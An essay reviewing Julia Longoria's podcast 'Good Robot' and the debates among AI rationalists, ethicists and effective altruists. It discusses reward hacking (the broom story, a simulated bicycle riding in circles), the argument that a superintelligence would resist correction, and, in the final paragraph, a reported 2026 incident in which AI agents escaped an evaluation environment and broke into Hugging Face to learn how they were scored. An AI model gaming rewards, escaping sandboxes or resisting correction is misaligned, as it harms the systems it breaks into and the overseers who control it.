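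Longoria shows the progress with an advert for men's perfume on the London Underground. GPT-2, a 2019 model, can only repeat that the Underground is a great place to advertise. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, suggests a slogan and a picture of the bottle among city lights.

She attributes the improvement to size and leaves out a difference in training. GPT-2 had only learned to continue a text, while OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The models in the perfume test therefore differ in training as well as size. Mentioning this would have helped her explanation, because a model that learns from approval may learn to seek it, like the girl with the broom.

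Size also matters to the safety argument because it affects whether an AI's makers can understand its decisions. Yudkowsky thought the best hope was an AI whose makers understood from the ground up why it made each decision. Piper says large language models are "the exact opposite of that". On Making Sense, Yudkowsky compares making one to growing an organism.

#### What the rationalists offer as evidence

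Longoria repeatedly asks how an AI could destroy humanity, and the rationalists answer with more thought experiments. One compares a conflict with AI to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. The comparison has some merit, since a medieval general could be sure of losing without being able to describe a missile. But it assumes the gap in power that a sceptic doubts. In a September 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill similarly objected that explanations of how AI would kill everyone always rely on "hand-wavy extrapolation". He was answering a former Anthropic employee who had confirmed that many of the company's researchers think this could happen by the end of the decade.

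People at LessOnline also estimate what they call P(doom), the probability that humanity doesn't survive in the long term. One person tells Longoria it is over 50 per cent, and another says 80 or 90. These are personal judgements that can't be checked against earlier cases, and they come from people who had travelled to a rationalist gathering, but they are good evidence of sincerity. In *Import AI 410*, Clark describes many people who go into AI policy as literally convinced that badly managed AI could end the world.

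Longoria finds it hard to imagine ChatGPT, or the Google system that suggested using glue to stick cheese to a pizza, becoming catastrophic. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on either of them. He said in 2023 that the systems of that time were not yet dangerous, but he wanted people to stop developing the technology because it was advancing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe.

### Episode 2: the AI ethicists

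In "Everything is not awesome", Longoria turns to researchers she calls AI ethicists, who put the present harms of AI ahead of a possible future catastrophe. According to Vox's *Future Perfect*, the episode is about who is responsible when a robot does bad things. Longoria had introduced the group with clips at the end of the first episode. These include a speaker dismissing Yudkowsky's claims as "word salad" and a complaint that a thought experiment is harmless until it "sucks up all of the money and the resources".

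Meredith Broussard, a journalist and professor who studies AI, stated the ethicists' position in a talk published by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2023). She calls AI computational statistics on steroids. She says that there is no existential risk to worry about right now and that people should attend to the harm AI is doing to real people. She cites the idea, from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, that automated systems discriminate by default. A program that learns from records of an unequal society will tend to repeat that inequality unless somebody intervenes.

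The ethicists can test their claims, while the rationalists have no comparable test for superintelligence. "Gender Shades", which Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published in 2018, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure lists the paper with its interview with Gebru. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time, but the worst of them was wrong about darker-skinned women more than a third of the time. Anyone could repeat the test, and the companies could improve their products.

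Gebru also questioned the bet on ever-larger language models before most people had heard of it. With Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" (2021). They argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents some people's views, that nobody can properly document so much of it, and that fluent sentences lead readers to imagine a mind behind them. Yudkowsky also disliked huge, opaque models, though for different reasons, so the two camps agree more than their tone suggests.

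Google forced Gebru out on 2 December 2020 after a long disagreement over the paper's release, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). She had been leading the company's ethical AI team with Mitchell. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru told the Ford Foundation (2023) that she was fired. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition supporting her. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, asks whether big technology companies can take criticism from within. Her case suggests that a company may be a poor judge of its own responsibility, at least when the criticism concerns a product central to its business.

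Ethicists seldom blame the robot. In an interview on TED Tech, Buolamwini discusses an eating-disorder charity that replaced human staff with a chatbot, which then gave people harmful advice. Talk of a machine with its own goals can draw attention away from people's decisions to make changes like this, which is probably the ethicists' best reason for disliking the paperclip story.

The rationalists have a good answer about evidence, which is that an extinction would happen only once, so waiting for documented harm would always mean acting too late. The ethicists can reply that the same reasoning would justify alarm about any disaster a clever person can describe. Neither reply refutes the other side's main claim. "Gender Shades" proves that a harm exists but doesn't show whether a superintelligence would be safe, and Yudkowsky's argument, if sound, holds regardless of how many programs are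 biased.

The camps compete for money and attention, but it is hard to tell how much the ethicists lose. A donor who gives because he fears extinction might not fund work on biased software if that fear went away. In October 2025, the writer Robert Wright and Liron Shapira, a campaigner for pausing AI, were still debating whether "doomerism" crowds out other worries (NonZero Newsletter, 2025).

Gebru also has a deeper objection. She and the philosopher Émile Torres group rationalism with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and they discuss its part in the race to build general AI in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*. On this view, the people who warn about superintelligence and the people who build it belong to the same group of movements. Longoria's history of OpenAI gives this some support. She also reports that critics cite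 the rationalists' mostly white membership and a past statement by Bostrom, for which he has apologised, that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people. These are fair reasons to ask whose interests a movement's members have in mind, but they can't settle whether its argument about machines is correct.

### Episode 3: effective altruism

The third episode's title, "Let's fix everything", is almost the same as Piper's summary of Harry Potter's ambition. In Vox's *Good Robot #3*, Longoria discusses a parable about a drowning child and the moral movement it started, and asks whether building AI is the way to do the most good.

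The parable comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Harris discusses it in *The Drowning Child Problem* with David Edmonds, who has written a book about it. You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Almost everyone agrees that you must wade in and save the child, even though you will ruin your clothes. Singer then asks what difference it would make if the child were far away. He argues that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, you ought to do it, and that a child dying of a preventable disease abroad has the same claim on you as the one in the pond.

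A common objection is that aid often fails. The economist Angus Deaton has criticised foreign aid on these grounds, and some charities do harm by propping up corrupt governments. Hear This Idea's *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism* gives the good reply that the argument holds even if most charities are useless, because some, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, demonstrably are not.

Effective altruism grew from this search for charities that work. Two guests on Clearer Thinking take it to mean using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its originators, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, which encourages people to give at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities, as he discusses in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*.

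The argument for moving from malaria to AI is mostly arithmetic. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Counting a thousand times as many people in future generations raises the figure to 8 million. A donor who accepts this reasoning will find it hard to justify spending on anything else, even if the chance of success is tiny. Effective altruists can also argue that companies already have some reason to fix a product that insults their customers, whereas hardly anyone used to work on preventing extinction.

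The weak point is the word "demonstrably". Researchers can count how many children die with and without mosquito nets, but nobody can observe a reduction of one in a million in the risk from a machine that doesn't exist. If the true reduction is zero, or the work makes things worse, the calculation fails. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, saw this difficulty early. In a 2013 conversation, he asked Yudkowsky and his colleagues whether their research was likely to help AI turn out well and whether they were aiming at the right people, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013). He would apply the same test to any charity, but in this case he had no trials to consult.

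Four years later Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky led, committed $30 million to OpenAI, and he joined its board. The answer to Longoria's question affects how to judge that grant. The money bought some influence over the outcome if Altman was right that careful people should build AI first, but it helped fund the danger if Yudkowsky was right. An ethicist would object to both descriptions because the people already being harmed by biased software had no say in where the money went.

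### Episode 4: what ordinary people can do

In the last episode, "Who, me?", Longoria asks what people can do as the world fills up with robots. Yudkowsky's answer leaves most people little to do. In a 2023 essay for Time, he wrote that everyone would die if work on AI went ahead, and concluded, "Shut it down." *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, objects that nobody is in a legal position to do so. It argues that stating the problem this way keeps Yudkowsky and his community from considering what they want from AI.

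The ethicists offer more to people with no power over an AI company. Travellers in the United States can decline a face scan at the airport. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, campaigned to make that choice clearer, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to put a notice about it on the scanning machines, as TED Tech reports. Gebru's colleagues at Google signed a petition. These actions work best against a particular product or employer. Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence, so a person who accepts Yudkowsky's two claims has to try to change what governments and AI companies do.

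## Longoria's own views on AI and how they have held up

For most of *Good Robot*, Longoria reports what other people believe, but she also gives her own opinions, chiefly in the first episode. She calls herself a "normie", internet slang for an ordinary person outside a subculture. She says on The TED AI Show that she isn't an AI scientist, that the subject feels beyond her expertise, and that she had been ignoring it until her new job at Vox made it hard to avoid. Her opening question is whether she should be afraid.

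The pose is honest and suits her. In her legal stories, she asks what a rule means and gets someone to explain it. In TED Tech's *AI, “normies,” and ethical consumption algorithms with Julia Longoria* (2025), Longoria and the host, Sherrell Dorsey, discuss how Longoria's Supreme Court reporting helps her condense a complicated subject.

Its drawback is that a newcomer can't always catch her own mistakes. Longoria describes Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office, as an early spellchecker and a language model trained on the dictionary. Clippy was in fact an assistant that popped up to offer help with jobs such as writing a letter. Longoria has also just defined a language model as a program that predicts the next word, which a program can't learn to do from a list of correct spellings. The mistake doesn't weaken her argument, but it shows how much she depends on her guides.

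Longoria's main guide in the first episode is Kelsey Piper, a Vox colleague and a member of the community under discussion. Piper moved to the Bay Area and lives with people whose blogs she had read at school. Her section of Vox, Future Perfect, helped make the series. Longoria discloses all of this to listeners. Piper is a good choice in some ways, since she can explain Yudkowsky's case to a stranger more patiently than he does. She also sees his failures, and thinks it was predictable that people who heard AI would be powerful would want to own it.

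But when Longoria wants to check something, she asks Piper. She has Piper restate Yudkowsky's argument without thought experiments, and later tries out another writer's comparison on her. The critics who appear at the end of the episode dismiss the whole subject. A researcher who thought superintelligence was possible but doubted it would be so hard to control would have tested Yudkowsky's argument better than either Piper or the critics.

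### Superintelligence and talk of God

Longoria says she still doesn't know exactly what superintelligence is. People told her it would be smarter, faster and more creative than humans, but not by how much or on what scale. Her complaint is fair when applied to anyone who predicts the year it will arrive, because there is no agreed test for it. The vagueness matters less to the argument about safety, which assumes only that an AI could outwit the people trying to stop it.

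The word also has "some religious vibes" for her, though she admits she is not the first to notice. She gives three examples. The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic wanted to make "machines of loving grace". The podcaster Joe Rogan asked Altman about trying to build God. Altman has called superintelligence "the magic intelligence in the sky", which sounds to Longoria like the way some people talk about God.

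In context, these quotations are weaker than they sound. "Machines of Loving Grace" is the title of an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who took the phrase from a poem by Richard Brautigan. In the essay, Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he warns against seeing technical goals in religious terms. Altman told Rogan that whatever OpenAI creates will still be subject to the laws of physics. His phrase about the sky may have been grandiose, but it was also a sales pitch. He used it in a 2023 interview with the Financial Times to describe what OpenAI sells through ChatGPT and its other products.

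Émile Torres, who devised the TESCREAL label with Gebru, makes a much stronger version of the comparison. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres describes the movements together as a secular religion that promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and, for people who have their bodies frozen, a kind of resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical, then embraced transhumanism, the movement to surpass the human body's limits through technology, and has since left that too. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL idea "highly polemical" and says it ignores much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, thinks it dishonest to group the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, with people who expect it to kill everyone or make them immortal.

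Even a close resemblance to religion would not show that the fear is mistaken. A flood forecast has something in common with the story of Noah, but the forecast may still be right. The comparison can, however, explain why people hold a belief so firmly and organise their lives around it.

Rationalists have objected to this kind of coverage, though the best-documented complaint is about another journalist, Cade Metz of The New York Times. In August 2025, five months after *Good Robot*, Metz wrote about the rationalists and their Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD asked Metz why he had called their concerns "near-religious" and why he had said in an audio commentary that the case for powerful AI was based on faith. ZMD argued that an argument can be uncertain without being a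 leap of faith. He cited a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. He also pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the danger above 50 per cent and did not get the idea from Harry Potter fan fiction.

Metz replied that nobody knows how to build such an AI, that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down. He saw his job as explaining to laypeople that well-informed experts disagree and that this community has driven much of what is happening. One reader of the interview partly agreed with him, saying that companies as famous as OpenAI and DeepMind came partly out of an internet ideology that hardly anyone has heard of, and that the public deserves to know about it. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*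 answers, in a follow-up message to Metz, that the religious angle can't explain why the ideology spread. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's vision of the future looks far more like a religion than Yudkowsky's does, but it didn't catch on in Silicon Valley in the same way.

ZMD is more convincing about the word "faith", and Metz is right that the culture is part of the story. The culture may matter more now than it did in 2025. In 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect, whose family and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack. Religion News Service reports that Andreessen blamed the preachers of an "apocalypse cult", so people with money at stake can also use the comparison with religion to attack each other.

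Longoria's version is much milder than Metz's. She makes the comparison about executives and their slogans, and she lets the rationalists give their reasons at length. But she also brings up their polyamory, from which a listener learns nothing about their beliefs on AI, and plays an attendee's joke about the kink community. She doesn't report their frustration with journalists who dwell on such things until later. The joke at least comes from someone explaining how to live well if only five or ten years are left. That explanation, like some rationalists' doubts about having children, shows people acting on what they believe about AI.

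### Present harms and the girl with the broom

Near the end of the first episode, Longoria says she is "not kept up at night about a hypothetical apocalypse". She has trouble worrying about what could happen when bad things seem to have started already. She says AI will threaten copywriters' jobs and could threaten everyone's. She wants to know what OpenAI is doing with her voice, and whether anything can be done about problems short of annihilation. Her focus on her own life fits the series, which Vox had advertised as an attempt to explain what AI meant for listeners' lives.

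This shows where her attention goes, but she doesn't argue that the apocalypse won't happen. The closest she comes is remarking that nobody ever talked about a cell phone apocalypse, which could just as well mean that people don't usually panic about new technology and have some reason to this time. She also grants the rationalists that nobody can point to the line of code that made a model better at writing perfume adverts, and she can see why building something big that you don't understand "is a scary idea". She therefore shares the ethicists' view of what to worry about first, while agreeing with Yudkowsky about what makes the machines frightening.

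The comparison that made the most sense to Longoria was Brian Christian's story of a girl who tips the dirt she has swept up back onto the floor to earn more praise for sweeping. Christian tells it in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), where the girl's father is the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths.

The father's mistake is to praise the act of sweeping. Suppose he gives his daughter one unit of praise each time she sweeps up the dirt, and says nothing when she tips it out. She can keep earning units by sweeping and tipping all day, while a child who sweeps once and stops gets only one. Now suppose he adds a unit when the floor gets cleaner and takes one away when it gets dirtier. Each round of sweeping and tipping then adds up to zero, and she can only come out ahead by leaving the floor clean. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version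 of this for learning programs. If the extra rewards depend only on changes in a score attached to each situation, they can't change which behaviour is best.

Programs do make the girl's mistake. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to reach a goal by rewarding it for getting closer. They didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Longoria had good reason to prefer the broom story to the paperclip one. It doesn't require a superintelligence, and it puts the fault in the praise rather than in the child. But it leaves out the most alarming part of the rationalists' argument, which is that the machine would resist being corrected. The father can see the floor and change what he praises, and his daughter can't stop him. A child also wants many things besides praise and will probably grow up to care whether the kitchen is clean. Piper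 finds serious similarities between raising children and training AI, but says that a parent wouldn't even want perfect control over a child. Many people would want something close to perfect control over a superintelligence.

The broom example shows how a machine could come to do the wrong thing, but not why people would be unable to correct it. Someone who thinks about AI this way can take the problem seriously without being very worried about it.

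### OpenAI and the use of journalists' work

Longoria's question about her voice was practical because her employer had a contract with OpenAI. On 29 May 2024 Vox Media, which owns Vox, announced a multi-year partnership with the company. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI may train its models on the publisher's archive and use its current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with a citation and a link. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), the two companies would also use OpenAI's technology to develop products for Vox Media's audience and advertisers. The Atlantic, which had co-produced *The Experiment*, made a similar deal on the same day.

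Staff at New York Magazine, another Vox Media title, learned of the agreement only when the company announced it. In contract talks that March, they had proposed standards for the use of AI. In its *STATEMENT* (2024), the New York Magazine Union objected to the suddenness of the deal and the lack of information about it. The union published the statement on 31 May, the day LessOnline opened in Berkeley.

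Longoria mentions the partnership twice in the first episode. The first time, she says she is not totally sure what it means. Later she says that OpenAI is probably training its model on the podcast, including the words she is speaking. She does well to raise it early and plainly, but the main terms had been public for more than nine months, and she could have explained them. Listeners would then have learned that her company had agreed to the training and that it stood to gain readers from ChatGPT.

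The tie could lead her to go easy on a company that does business with her employer, or to resent one that uses her work without asking her. The episode shows little sign of leniency, since it gives Yudkowsky plenty of room to accuse OpenAI of risking disaster. Resentment is at least possible, given how often she comes back to her own voice.

She spoke about the series on *The Gray Area*, another Vox podcast, on 7 April 2025 and on TED Tech on 18 April. In the TED Tech interview, she and Dorsey discussed the ideological divide among people working on AI and the industry's "pilfering" of work by authors and journalists. The word comes from the programme's summary and may not be Longoria's. It fits the books that AI companies took without permission, but it doesn't really fit Vox, whose owner licensed the archive. Journalists there object that their employer made the decision without them.

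The two also talked about using algorithms to ensure ethical consumption and better information. This is more hopeful than anything in the first episode, and it would reverse the practice *Rabbit Hole* found at YouTube, where the software picked whatever kept people watching. But somebody would have to define ethical consumption and good information for the program. Both are much harder to measure than the dirt on a floor, and a program that learned from clicks or ratings might end up seeking approval, as the girl did.

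### Reception and the events of 2026

*Good Robot* spread mainly through podcasts connected to Longoria or to the subject. WNYC's *Julia Longoria Presents Good Robot* (2025) recommended it to subscribers of *The Experiment* on 28 March, nearly three years after that show ended, and The TED AI Show shared the first episode two weeks later. Critics seem to have paid it little attention, and the rationalists don't appear to have published a reply. Longoria, who is now at ProPublica, has apparently said nothing more about AI in public since those April interviews, so it is unclear whether she has changed her mind.

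Events in 2026 gave Longoria reason to reconsider her views on AI. In March 2025 she had called it a technology "really still in its infancy" and found it hard to imagine something like ChatGPT becoming catastrophic. That October, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2. Such rapid growth fits her description of AI as being in its infancy, but it means the description is no longer reassuring. It also makes her worry about jobs look justified, although the index doesn't measure how many people have lost work. Catastrophe became easier to picture in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into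 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported that August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined in, and that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In this they were more like the girl and her broom than the paperclip machine, except that they also broke out of their test environment to learn what would be rewarded. People noticed the break-in and investigated it, so it leaves open whether anyone could stop a far more capable system. It also leaves open whether Longoria should worry about such a system before the harm that AI is already doing.
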